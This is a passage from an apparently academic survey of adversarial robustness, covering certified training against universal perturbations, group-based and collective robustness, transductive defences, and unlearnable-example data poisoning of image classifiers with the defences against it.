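We can see the effect by adding a plus example D at 0.3 to points A, B and C, where C is a plus example at 1.6. A left shift of more than 0.6 makes the classifier wrong on A and D, and no shift within the radius causes more than two errors, so the worst universal error rate is one half. The list $C_2$ contains only left shifts of more than 0.6, which cause no errors on B or C, so $\mathcal{E}(2)$ is also one half under the 0-1 loss. The list $C_1$ also includes right shifts that make the classifier wrong on B, so $\mathcal{E}(1)$ is three quarters, the same as the per-instance error rate.

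Xu and Singh use $k = 2$. The theorem covers this choice only if $\kappa^*$ is at least 2, but they argue only that it is safe to assume $\kappa^*$ is at least 1. Without D, for instance, no shift harms two points, so $C_2$ is empty even though a universal attacker can still cause one error. On a whole image dataset, the worst universal perturbation will nearly always harm more than one image, but this is less certain in the small batches the method trains on.

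### Testing each image on the others' perturbations

Calculating $C_2$ exactly would be too slow. Xu and Singh's Theorem 2 shows that the trainer can bound the two-common loss for image $i$ by searching only the perturbations that harm other images in the batch, because these include every perturbation that harms both image $i$ and another image.

CITRUS runs a PGD attack on every image in a batch to find a perturbation $v_j$ for each image $j$. It then adds up the IBP losses on small boxes around image $i$ plus each of the other images' perturbations:

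$$\sum_{j \ne i} L_{\text{IBP}}(\theta, x_i + v_j, y_i, \tau).$$

The attacks on A, C and D push left, and the attack on B pushes right. The trainer tests B only on left shifts, which move it further from the boundary, so B adds no errors even though its own attack would succeed. The trainer still tests A and D on the left shifts found for each other.

Like SABR's, this training loss is not a proven bound, because the search may miss the worst perturbation and one small box per image may not contain all the perturbations that harm it.

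Xu and Singh trained with batches of five, so each image had four boxes. CITRUS took roughly four to five times as long as SABR to train on CIFAR-10, and its running time grows with the square of the batch size.

The table compares the results. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet. "Certified universal" is the accuracy that a version of RACoon could prove on sets of five images, where all the images in a set share the same perturbation but different sets can have different ones.

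| Training method | CIFAR-10, radius 2: clean | Certified universal | CIFAR-10, radius 8: clean | Certified universal | TinyImageNet, radius 1: clean | Certified universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84% | 59.41% | 48.94% | 39.05% | 25.92% | 18.50% |
| SABR | 79.24% | 65.38% | 52.38% | 41.57% | 28.85% | 21.53% |
| TAPS | 79.76% | 66.62% | 52.82% | 40.90% | 28.98% | 24.71% |
| CITRUS | 83.45% | 66.98% | 63.12% | 39.88% | 35.62% | 26.27% |

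CITRUS had the highest clean and certified accuracy at a radius of 2 and on TinyImageNet. At a radius of 8, its clean accuracy was more than ten points above the others', but SABR and TAPS had slightly higher certified accuracy, even though they train against a per-instance attacker.

Müller and colleagues list an even stronger per-instance method at this radius. SortNet, a network whose design limits how much its outputs can change, has 54.8% clean accuracy and 40.4% certified accuracy against per-instance attacks. That certificate also covers universal perturbations, so SortNet's guarantee against them is slightly higher than that of CITRUS. The reason to choose CITRUS at a radius of 8 is therefore its clean accuracy.

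In an ablation by Xu and Singh, defending each image against its own worst perturbation greatly reduced clean accuracy and barely improved the universal guarantee. When they added the box around each image's own perturbation, clean accuracy at a radius of 8 fell from 63.12% to 50.24%, while certified universal accuracy rose only from 39.88% to 40.06%. In a separate measurement, the loss from the image's own box was much larger than the loss from the other boxes.

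Larger boxes or batches also tended to lower clean accuracy and raise certified accuracy. The table has only one setting for each method and radius, so different settings might narrow the gaps. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) searched systematically over the settings of per-instance methods and found much less progress in recent years than earlier papers had claimed, especially at larger radii. SABR generally did best at high clean accuracy, while a later method, MTL-IBP, gave stronger guarantees. A similar search that included CITRUS would make its advantage easier to judge.

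### Certificates for sets of five images

Proving a lower bound on accuracy under one perturbation shared by the whole test set would take too much computation, so Xu and Singh certify five images at a time. The attacker can then choose a new perturbation for each set of five. This attacker is at least as strong as one that must use the same perturbation on every image, so the average certified accuracy over the sets is a valid lower bound on accuracy under a single perturbation.

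The bound may be loose even with a perfect verifier. For the four points, a single shift causes at most two errors, so the worst accuracy is 50%. But if the verifier puts A and D in one set and B and C in another, the attacker can shift the first pair left and the second pair right, causing three errors and reducing the certified accuracy to 25%.

RACoon is also incomplete, meaning it may fail to prove a true claim. A low certified accuracy can therefore come from a vulnerable network, the division into small sets, or a network that is hard to analyse. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8, networks with universal and class-wise adversarial training had certified universal accuracies of 0.87% and 1.51%, and a PGD-trained network had 0%. These figures don't show that attacks on the networks succeed. Benz and colleagues measured 94.8% accuracy for their class-wise network under a universal perturbation.

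PGD-trained networks are hard to certify partly because many of their neurons can switch on or off within the allowed region. Using IBP at a radius of 2, Müller and colleagues could not rule out such a switch for 65.5% of ReLU units in a PGD-trained network, compared with 3.7% in a SABR network and 1.2% in an IBP-trained one.

The CITRUS network's accuracy under the worst universal perturbation must lie between 39.88% and its clean accuracy of 63.12%. For the class-wise network, the proven lower limit is 1.51% and the best measured upper limit is 94.8%. CITRUS could be more accurate under attack only if some universal perturbation lowered the class-wise network's accuracy more than 31 points below that measurement. Someone who needs a proof has good reason to choose CITRUS, but the class-wise network is far more accurate on the attacks tested so far.

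## Attacks on groups of inputs and linked predictions

Robust accuracy and certified accuracy both score each input separately, which can mislead when the attacker's success depends on several outcomes together. Suppose a malware detector has a robust accuracy of 95% on malicious files, so an attacker can disguise one file in twenty. An attacker who sends fifty randomly chosen files and needs only one to get through succeeds with probability $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%. If the attacker sends three such files and needs all of them to get through, the probability is about 0.01%.

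In both cases, only the attacker's goal links the files. In other systems, the classifier itself links inputs, because its prediction for one input depends on others.

### Group-based robustness

In *Group-based Robustness*, Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2023) define group-based robustness as the probability that an attacker loses the following game. A set of inputs is drawn, and the attacker alters some of them within the allowed limits. Each altered input $x'$ gives a pair $(f(x), \tilde f(x'))$, where $f(x)$ is the true class of the original input $x$ and $\tilde f(x')$ is the class the classifier predicts for $x'$. The attacker wins if the set of these pairs is on a list $\mathcal{I}$ of winning sets.

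Ordinary robustness is a special case in which every winning set contains one pair. An untargeted attacker succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attacker needs a particular one.

In one of their scenarios, an attacker wants cars to brake suddenly and alters speed-limit signs so that a car classifies them as "stop", "no entry", "no vehicles" or a limit of at most half the real one. Making the car classify a 30 km/h sign as 50 km/h would count as an error in ordinary robust accuracy, but it wouldn't help this attacker.

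In another scenario, a bank vault opens only if a face-recognition system identifies three different members of staff. Suppose the system mistakes all ten burglars in a gang for the same employee and makes no other errors. Its robust accuracy on the burglars is 0%, but the vault stays shut. A second system has a robust accuracy of 70% because it recognises seven of the burglars whatever they do, but it mistakes the other three for three different employees, so the vault opens.

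To compare the measures on real networks, Lin and colleagues trained, for each combination of network design and norm, 100 traffic-sign classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The correlation between group-based robustness and each of the usual measures (clean accuracy, untargeted robustness and targeted robustness) was always between −0.4 and 0.4. Choosing the network with the best ordinary robust accuracy would therefore be a poor way to find the one that best resists the braking attack.

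Lin and colleagues attacked one sign at a time in this experiment, so the measures disagree because they count different errors, not because the signs are linked. Networks that share a design and training data also tend to have similar ordinary robustness, which makes a correlation between the measures harder to detect. The measures might agree more across very different networks.

An attacker with several acceptable target classes could run a separate search for each, but this is slow. Lin and colleagues instead use a loss that covers the whole set $T$ of targets. Apart from a tiny constant, it is

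$$\sum_{i \notin T} \max\left(0,\; Z_i - \max_{t \in T} Z_t\right),$$

where $Z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$. The loss reaches zero when some target class outscores every class outside $T$. With 50 targets on ImageNet, an attack with this loss took about 5 seconds per batch, while trying every target took about 280.

The vault example needs a different search, because the attacker has to choose which burglar should imitate which employee. Lin and colleagues estimate how likely each pair is to succeed from the loss before the attack or after a single step, then run full attacks on the most promising pairs first. On ImageNet, with classes in place of people and an $\ell_2$ limit on the changes, their best strategy needed 0.8% to 4.5% as many attempts as choosing pairs at random. On photographs of faces, where the attacker could alter only a glasses-shaped region, it needed 12% to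 49% as many. They tested only groups that contained enough successful pairs, so these figures don't measure how often the attacker succeeds.

A classifier that never predicts "stop" would resist the braking attack but would be useless. Lin and colleagues therefore adapt adversarial training to raise group-based robustness while keeping accuracy on the classes that attackers want to imitate. Their defence achieved up to 3.52 times the group-based robustness of existing defences, with similar clean accuracy.

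### Classifiers that use links between examples

Collective classification labels a set of linked objects together. A spam page, for instance, is more likely to link to other spam pages, so a classifier can use the links as well as the words on each page. An associative Markov network does this by choosing the labels with the highest total score:

$$\sum_{i,j,k} w_j^k\, x_{ij}\, y_i^k \;+\; \sum_{(i,i') \in E,\; k} w_e^k\, y_i^k\, y_{i'}^k.$$

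Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if page $i$ contains word $j$, $y_i^k$ is 1 if page $i$ receives label $k$, and $E$ is the set of links. The first sum scores the words on each page. The second raises the score when linked pages have the same label, because the weights $w_e^k$ can't be negative. Adding a word to one page can therefore change the label of another.

Torkamani and Lowd (2013), in *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*, train such a network against an attacker who may change up to $D$ features in total, such as the presence of a word, across the whole graph. The attacker may use all of these changes on a few influential pages.

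The trainer requires the correct labels to outscore every other labelling by a margin that grows with the number of wrong labels, even after the worst $D$ changes. The attacker looks for the changes and the wrong labelling that violate this requirement most. Torkamani and Lowd turn that search into a linear program and replace it with its dual, an equivalent minimisation. The trainer is also minimising, so the two problems merge into one convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve in polynomial time. Torkamani's 2013 project report, also titled *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*, proves that with two classes, allowing fractional changes and labels gives the attacker no advantage, so the weights are optimal.

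The experiments used artificial graphs, political blogs and Reuters news articles. Torkamani compared the method with an ordinary SVM, a robust SVM that ignores links, and an associative network trained without an attacker. The test attacker could change up to 25% of the features. The new method had the lowest error at almost every attack strength.

Tuning the method for an attacker who changes 20% of the features had little effect on accuracy on unaltered data. The error rose by less than 1% for the artificial graphs and the Reuters articles. It fell slightly for the blogs, possibly because their vocabulary had changed between training and testing and the method also protects against such changes.

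Links can help a classifier under a weak attack but harm it under a strong one. At small attack budgets, the associative network trained without an attacker did better than the robust SVM. As the budget grew, the network mislabelled enough pages for the links to spread the errors, and on some splits of the blog data it did worse than the ordinary SVM. Random changes to the same number of features had little effect on any method.

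The simulated attacker maximised the margin violation because maximising the number of errors is NP-hard. As with the hinge loss on the three points, the attack that maximises the margin violation may not cause the most errors, so the worst-case error could be higher than the measured error.

*Adversarial Statistical Relational AI* (Lowd, 2016) describes a later result that extends Xu and colleagues' theorem to linked predictions. If the attacker can shift the features that the network sums over the whole graph, and a norm limits the total shift, training against that attacker is equivalent to adding a dual-norm penalty on the weights. For example, an $\ell_1$ limit leads to a penalty on the largest weight. In the earlier experiments, training against the attacker had a similar effect, spreading the weight over many words instead of concentrating it on a few.

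Torkamani and Lowd's attacker can't add or remove links, although web spammers often add them by posting in the comments on other people's sites. Zhou and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks*, let the attacker change the links of an associative Markov network at test time. Finding the worst change exactly is a hard integer problem, so they relax it and derive a convex quadratic upper bound.

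### Certificates for a single altered graph

Graph neural networks also use links, but they combine each node's features with its neighbours' instead of choosing all the labels jointly. In a citation graph, a two-layer network's prediction for a paper depends only on papers up to two links away, which form the prediction's receptive field.

Earlier methods certified each prediction separately and counted how many were safe. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Collective Robustness Certificates* that this count lets the attacker use a different altered graph against each prediction. A real attacker must choose one graph for all of them, much as a universal attacker must choose one perturbation, and changes that affect one part of the graph leave less budget for the rest.

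Their collective certificate starts from the separate ones. For each node $n$, let $p_n$ be the smallest number of changes at which the separate certificate fails. The attacker makes $b_m$ changes at node $m$, up to a total of $r$. If $R_n$ is the receptive field of node $n$, the certificate guarantees at least

$$\min_b \; \#\Big\{ n : \sum_{m \in R_n} b_m < p_n \Big\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_m b_m \le r$$

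unchanged predictions. The symbol $\#$ means "the number of". Changes outside a node's receptive field can't affect its prediction, so they don't count towards $p_n$.

For example, suppose papers P and Q cite each other and R has no links. The network has one layer, so P and Q are in each other's receptive fields and R's contains only R. Let $p_n = 2$ for all three and let the attacker make two changes. Separate certificates guarantee none of the predictions, because two changes might alter any one of them. But if the attacker makes both changes at P, the prediction for R is safe, and if both are at R, the predictions for P and Q are safe. The collective certificate therefore guarantees that one prediction stays unchanged, though not which one. If the attacker can make four changes, it guarantees none.

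The result depends on how the papers are linked. If none of the three had links, two changes could overturn only one prediction, and the collective certificate would guarantee the other two. If P and R both had links to Q, the attacker could make both changes at Q, which would lie in all three receptive fields, so the collective certificate would be no better than the separate ones.

On large graphs, Schuchardt and colleagues make the calculation much faster by allowing fractional changes and partly overturned predictions. This relaxation can only lower the computed minimum, so the guarantee remains valid.

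An average certifiable radius summarises the results by weighting each budget $r$ by the share of predictions certified at that budget. The table gives the results for Citeseer, a graph of 2,110 papers.

| Allowed changes | Separate certificates | Collective certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting features | 7.18 | 351.73 |
| Adding features, at most 21 per paper | 17.12 | 971.36 |

The two rows aren't directly comparable because they use different separate certificates. The budget covers the whole graph, and the average gives considerable weight to large budgets at which only some predictions remain safe. The large gains therefore don't mean that a typical prediction can withstand hundreds of changes near it. A comparison on another citation graph, Cora-ML, is easier to interpret. At least half the predictions were safe against up to 6 feature deletions with separate certificates, and up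 to 39 with the collective certificate.

These figures count predictions that stay the same, whether right or wrong. The advantage also disappears if the attacker can freely add links, because any paper could then enter any other paper's receptive field. Schuchardt and colleagues can still certify predictions against link deletions, and limiting the deletions per paper helps. On Cora-ML, with 1,000 deletions in total, allowing at most one per paper more than doubled the share of certified predictions.

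### Models that adapt to a batch of test inputs

A transductive defence updates a classifier after receiving a batch of test inputs, then labels the same batch. The update is meant to adapt the classifier to the attack, but it also allows one input to influence the prediction for another.

Suppose the classifier places its boundary at the average of the batch. With the three points A at 0.6, B at −0.6 and C at 1.6, the boundary is at 0.53 and the classifier labels all three correctly. If the attacker moves only C, to 2.6, the boundary moves to 0.87 and the classifier mislabels A, which the attacker hasn't touched. But a universal perturbation has no effect on this classifier, because the boundary shifts by the same amount as the points.

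Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{V' \in N(V)} \; L\big(\Gamma(U'),\, V'\big).$$

Here $V$ is the clean batch with its labels, $N(V)$ contains the batches in which each input has changed by less than $\varepsilon$, $U'$ is the altered batch without labels, and $\Gamma(U')$ is the network that the defence produces from it. The set $N(V)$ is a product set, but the loss doesn't split into separate terms, because every altered input can affect the network that labels all the others.

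Changing the batch also changes the network under attack, so a batch that fools the current network may not fool the next one. Chen and colleagues deal with this by looking for a batch that fools many possible networks. Their attack has four steps:

1. Alter the batch to fool the original network.
2. Run a copy of the defence on the altered batch to obtain an adapted network.
3. Alter the clean batch again, this time to fool all the networks obtained so far.
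4. Repeat the second and third steps, and keep the batch that does the most damage.

The attacker knows the defence but not the random numbers it will use. Chen and colleagues tested five defences, four of them on CIFAR-10:

- RMC retrains the network on the stored training examples most similar to each test input, and carries the updated network over to the next input.
- DENT adjusts a few of the network's parameters to make its answers more confident.
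- DANN trains a new network on labelled training images and the unlabelled test batch, and tries to make the two sets look alike to the network.
- Transductive adversarial training, which Chen and colleagues propose, repeats adversarial training with new random numbers after the batch arrives.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 8. The third column gives the adaptive defence's accuracy on images that AutoAttack had altered to fool a fixed network. The fourth gives the lowest accuracy under any attack they tried. For comparison, the last column gives the accuracy of a fixed network under AutoAttack.

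| Defence | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack on a fixed network | Strongest attack tested | Fixed network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary network | 93.1% | 94.2% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| RMC, PGD-trained network | 90.9% | 77.9% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| DENT, network by Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 87.4% | 61.7% | 58.4% | 57.3% |
| DANN | 89.6% | 66.6% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Transductive adversarial training | 88.5% | 72.1% | 54.1% | 45.3% |

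RMC with an ordinary network scored higher on the AutoAttack images than on clean ones, which suggests the attack was unsuited to the defence. Under the strongest attack, the PGD-trained network was less robust with RMC than without adaptation.

DENT seemed to raise robust accuracy from the fixed network's 57.3% to 80.1% when AutoAttack targeted the adapting network directly. But Chen and colleagues reduced DENT's accuracy to 58.4% by running PGD on the fixed network with a loss that favours confident mistakes. For this defence, choosing a suitable loss mattered more than simulating the adaptation.

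In these tests, the inputs arrived in their natural order. A stronger attacker could collect many inputs, alter them and choose their order, which also determines which inputs share a batch. Chen and colleagues report that this attacker breaks DENT completely.

Transductive adversarial training was the only one of the four that clearly improved on ordinary adversarial training, by 8.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on MNIST. Some of this gain probably comes from the attacker having to prepare the batch before the final network exists. Mądry and colleagues' network, which didn't adapt, was also harder to fool with gradients from an independently trained copy than with its own. The defence has to repeat adversarial training for every batch, which would be impractical for a service that must answer quickly.

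## Tampering with stored training data

When a poisoner has altered the stored training images, the trainer has no originals to go back to. The poisoner may not be hostile. In much of this research, the assumed poisoner is someone who adds faint noise to the photographs they post online so that companies can't usefully train on them. A defence in this setting is anything the trainer does to learn from the photographs despite the noise.

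Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, write the poisoner's problem on two levels. In the notation of robust training, it is

$$\max_{(\delta_1, \dots, \delta_m) \in \Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ L(\theta^*, x, y) \right] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^m L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

Poisoning can be written as a two-level optimization problem. At the lower level, the trainer fits the parameters $\theta^*$ to the altered images. At the upper level, the poisoner chooses the changes that make $\theta^*$ perform worst on clean test data. The labels stay correct, and the changes are usually too small to notice.

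Sample-wise noise gives each image its own pattern within the radius $\varepsilon$, so $\Delta$ is a product set, while class-wise noise gives all images of a class the same pattern. Even when $\Delta$ is a product set, the poisoner can't solve the problem one image at a time, because the changes affect the test loss only through $\theta^*$, which depends on all the images together. Solving it exactly would require training a new network for every combination of changes, so poisoners use approximations.

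### Noise that lowers the training loss

In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) replaced the two-level problem with an easier one, in which the noise and the network are both optimised to minimise the training loss. If the noise brings an image's loss close to zero, the gradient is also close to zero, and the network learns little else from that image.

Error-minimising noise is made by training a network for a few steps, using PGD to adjust the noise so that the loss falls, and repeating both steps until the network makes almost no errors on the altered images. For class-wise noise, PGD adjusts one shared pattern using each image in the class in turn. Class-wise universal training also keeps one pattern per class, but its patterns raise the loss and change throughout training.

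Sample-wise noise of radius 8 reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images from about 95% to 19.9%, and class-wise noise of the same radius reduced it to 16.4%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from about 71% to 14.8% with sample-wise noise and to 4.0% with class-wise noise.

Class-wise noise did more damage even though every class-wise combination is also in the sample-wise set. The best sample-wise noise must therefore be at least as harmful, but Huang and colleagues didn't find it. Later searches came closer. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) proposes sample-wise noise that lowered the accuracy of the same kind of network to 9.95% on CIFAR-10 and 1.17% on CIFAR-100, about what guessing would achieve.

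Random noise does far more damage when all images of a class share the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues found that random noise lowered accuracy only from 94.5% to 94.1%, but when Sandoval-Segura and colleagues gave each class one random pattern, accuracy fell to 10.0%. A poisoner who uses a shared pattern therefore doesn't have to optimise it. However, Huang and colleagues found that a trainer can avoid much of the damage from class-wise random noise by stopping after about 15 passes through the data, before the network learns to rely on the noise.

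### An easy feature in place of the real ones

A pattern that appears in every image of a class, and in no other images, predicts the label perfectly. A network that learns the pattern classifies the training images correctly without learning what the objects look like. It then fails on test images because they don't contain the pattern.

A task with two features shows what happens to the boundary. Suppose the real feature averages 1 in the plus class and −1 in the minus class, with a standard deviation of 1. The other feature averages zero in both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best linear classifier uses only the real feature and is 84.1% accurate.

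The poisoner now adds 0.25 to the second feature of every plus example and subtracts 0.25 from that of every minus example. The change is small, but it is five times the feature's standard deviation. The best classifier for the altered data gives the second feature 100 times the weight of the real feature, which turns the boundary by almost a right angle. The classifier is almost perfect on the altered examples, but its accuracy on clean ones is only 57.8%, because its output depends mostly on random variation in the second feature.

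Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found such easy features in four kinds of sample-wise noise. They separated the noise from the images, labelled each noise pattern with its image's class, and trained a linear classifier on the patterns. The classifier fitted at least 91.5% of the patterns in every case, and usually all of them, whereas a linear classifier fitted 49.9% of the clean images.

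To check that easy features are enough to cause the damage, they made noise without looking at any images. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube, drew a random point near that corner for each image, and turned the point into a coarse pattern of patches. The noise took less than three seconds to make for CIFAR-10 and reduced accuracy to 13.5%.

### Different patterns that aren't independent

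Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise gives each image a different pattern, but the patterns within a class are all variations of a common pattern. The optimised noise they examined also clustered by class. Sample-wise noise can therefore have almost the same effect as class-wise noise.

The way poisoners produce the noise helps explain this. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, introduced DeepConfuse, which uses a single network to generate all the noise. The generator takes an image and outputs a pattern for it, so the patterns differ but all depend on the same parameters. Each round of its training has two stages:

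1. A classifier trains from scratch on the altered images, and the method records its parameters at each step.
2. The method goes back over these steps. At each one, it calculates how an update on altered images would change the classifier, and adjusts the generator so that the updated classifier does worse on clean images.

DeepConfuse lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.3% to 28.8%. On MNIST, where the noise could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 0.25%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the classifier had learned rules that were systematically wrong. When Feng and colleagues gave the classifiers only the noise generated for test images, the classifiers predicted the images' labels with 95.2% accuracy on MNIST and 73.0% on CIFAR-10.

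Zhu and colleagues make the best noise pattern for one image depend more directly on the other images in the batch. Their method adjusts the noise so that a network's internal features become more alike for images of the same class and less alike for images of different classes.

Linear patterns don't account for every case. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested autoregressive noise, which a fixed procedure generates without optimisation. A linear classifier fitted 39.6% of these patterns, compared with 53.9% of clean images, but the noise still reduced a network's accuracy to 13.8%. Zhu and colleagues add that linear classifiers trained on altered images keep more than 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while deep networks can fall to 10%.

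They propose a broader explanation based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Across the kinds of noise they compared, accuracy tended to fall more when a network's features for altered images shared less information with its features for clean ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. This result is suggestive, but it comes from about ten kinds of noise, and mutual information is hard to estimate for high-dimensional data.

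A network that learns the easy feature can still learn the real ones. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on altered images and retrained only the last layer on 5,000 clean images. One network, trained on images with noise that raises the loss, reached 70.0% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for a network with random parameters, so it had evidently learned a good deal about the real objects. A network trained with class-wise error-minimising noise reached only 34.1%. Low test accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a company's model has learned nothing from someone's photographs.

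### Altering only part of the data

Huang and colleagues altered random shares of the CIFAR-10 training set. Altering all of it reduced accuracy below 20%, but when they altered 80%, accuracy was 86.9% with sample-wise noise and 87.2% with class-wise noise. The network can't classify the remaining clean images by the added pattern, so it has to learn real features.

A poisoner who wants to ruin the classifier must alter nearly all the training data, but someone who only wants to make their own images useless for training can alter much less. Training on the clean 20% alone gave 84.3% accuracy, and adding the 40,000 altered images raised it by less than three points. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports the same pattern for newer kinds of noise, with mixed data only slightly better than the clean part alone.

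The damage is much greater when the poisoner controls a whole class. Yu and colleagues added error-minimising noise to all the training images of one CIFAR-10 class. Accuracy was 2.4% on that class and 94.6% on the others. In a face recognition test, Huang and colleagues protected 50 of 10,575 people, and the network recognised clean photographs of them 16% of the time and of everyone else 86% of the time. It could still tell fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned to compare faces from the photographs of unprotected people.

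### What defences recover and what they cost

Adversarial training is a natural defence because each altered image lies within $\varepsilon$ of its original. A simulated attacker with the same radius can undo the alteration, so the loss under attack on an altered image is at least as high as the loss on its original. Training that makes the loss under attack small therefore also makes the loss on the original images small.

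In the two-feature task, adversarial training with a radius of 0.25 makes the second feature useless and restores accuracy to 84.1%. With a radius of 0.125, the added pattern is still useful to the classifier, and clean accuracy reaches only 62.9%.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared adversarial training with orthogonal projection, a defence that needs less computation. Orthogonal projection trains a linear classifier on the altered images, then removes from every image the directions that this classifier uses. The table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its top row shows how much accuracy each defence loses when the training data are clean.

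| Training images | No defence | Adversarial training, radius 8 | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.4% | 87.2% | 90.2% |
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 24.6% | 85.6% | 65.2% |
| Error-minimising noise, class-wise | 14.5% | 85.6% | 90.0% |
| Random noise, class-wise | 10.0% | 86.4% | 90.4% |
| Autoregressive noise, sample-wise | 13.8% | 84.1% | 13.0% |

Orthogonal projection almost completely removes the effect of class-wise noise, because a linear classifier easily finds a pattern that every image of a class shares. It is unreliable against sample-wise noise. Adversarial training works about equally well against both kinds, but only if the noise is within its radius. Against a class-wise method that can change a single pixel by any amount, adversarial training reached only 11.8% accuracy, while orthogonal projection reached 87.9%.

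Random image transformations, by contrast, help less against class-wise noise than against sample-wise noise. When Huang and colleagues trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, accuracy rose to 58.5% with sample-wise noise but only to 17.6% with class-wise noise.

Class-wise noise is also easier to detect. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that averaging a class's images can make the pattern visible, because averaging blurs the objects but not the pattern. Yu and colleagues warn that if a single altered image leaks, a trainer could remove the shared pattern from all the related images. Zhu and colleagues cite a detector for sample-wise noise that uses simple networks to look for patterns that are too easy to learn. They also found that some altered datasets, including those with autoregressive noise, are about as hard to separate linearly as clean data, so a test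 based on linear separability would probably miss them.

Zhu and colleagues' 2026 results show how much both attacks and defences have improved. The table compares their noise with the older error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10. AVA, which uses diffusion models, and D-VAE are defences against altered training data.

| Defence | Clean training images | Change from no defence | Error-minimising noise | Zhu and colleagues' noise |
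|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | – | 24.2% | 10.0% |
| Mixup | 95.8% | +1.4 | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Adversarial training, radius 4 | 89.8% | −4.7 | 84.3% | 31.8% |
| Adversarial training, radius 8 | 85.1% | −9.4 | 84.6% | 70.6% |
| JPEG compression, quality 10 | 83.1% | −11.3 | 82.9% | 81.9% |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 | 88.2% | −6.3 | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| AVA | 89.2% | −5.3 | 86.6% | 86.2% |
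| D-VAE | 93.3% | −1.2 | 91.4% | 84.9% |

The new noise is much harder to remove by adversarial training, even when the training radius equals the noise radius. The guarantee for adversarial training holds only if the trainer makes the loss under attack small, and that loss remains substantial on CIFAR-10. But ordinary JPEG compression restores accuracy to at least 80% with either kind of noise. A trainer can also try several defences and keep the best, while the owner of a photograph can't change the noise after someone has copied the photograph.

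Adversarial training can itself lower accuracy, and that loss is easily mistaken for an effect of the noise it defends against. Huang and colleagues count the drop from 95% to 85% accuracy under adversarial training as partial success for their noise, but in Zhu and colleagues' tests adversarial training gave 85.1% on clean images and 84.6% on images with that noise. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that adversarial training on its altered images reached only 74.5%, a figure it describes as 21.5% below training on the originals. If the model trained on the originals had ordinary training, some of that gap comes from adversarial training itself.

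### Reducing the robustness gained from adversarial training

A poisoner may also want to make the trained classifier easier to attack. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) shows that error-minimising noise can do this even when the trainer uses adversarial training.

In the earlier Gaussian task, for example, the plus-class averages are 1.5 for the strong feature and 0.2 for each of the twenty weak ones, so adversarial training on clean data with a radius of 0.25 drops the weak features. If the poisoner shifts every feature of the training examples by 0.25 towards the correct class, these averages rise to 1.75 and 0.45. The weak features then look reliable even under the simulated attack, so adversarial training keeps them.

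The simulated attacker brings the averages back to 1.5 and 0.2, and the trainer ends up with the ordinary classifier. Its accuracy under attack is 83.1% instead of 89.4%. Its clean accuracy is 96.0% instead of 93.3%, so a trainer who checks only clean accuracy would think the altered data were better.

If the poisoner shifts the features the other way, the weak averages become −0.05, and adversarial training drops them as before. Tao and colleagues prove both results for a similar task. They also prove that, after the harmful shift, the trainer needs a radius of $\varepsilon$ plus the weak features' original average to drop those features. That radius is 0.45 in this example. For any data, a radius of $2\varepsilon$ is enough to protect against test-time attacks of radius $\varepsilon$, because the attacked test image and the altered version are each within $\varepsilon$ of the clean image,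 so they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart.

For real images, Tao and colleagues first trained a network to be slightly robust, with a radius of 2. They then changed each training image by up to 8 to lower that network's loss. They computed each image's change separately, but all the changes depend on the same network. If that network were linear, the changes would be exactly class-wise noise. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks after adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

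| Training images | Training radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack, radius 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 82.2% | 47.0% |
| Huang and colleagues' noise | 8 | 83.7% | 47.3% |
| Noise that raises the loss | 8 | 77.4% | 46.1% |
| Tao and colleagues' noise | 8 | 88.1% | 35.4% |
| Tao and colleagues' noise | 14 | 80.0% | 48.6% |

Only Tao and colleagues' noise greatly reduced robustness, so lowering the loss isn't enough by itself to do so. They attribute the effect to the noise strengthening brittle features already in the images. The same noise is fairly weak against ordinary training, lowering clean accuracy only to 75.9%. Training with a radius of 14 restored the lost robustness, but clean accuracy was about eight points lower than with a radius of 8 on the same images.

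Altering part of the data still reduced robustness somewhat. With 80% of the images altered, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 43.7%, compared with 50.6% for a fully clean training set. But training on the clean 20% alone gave 38.0%, so a trainer who could identify the altered images would lose robustness by throwing them away.
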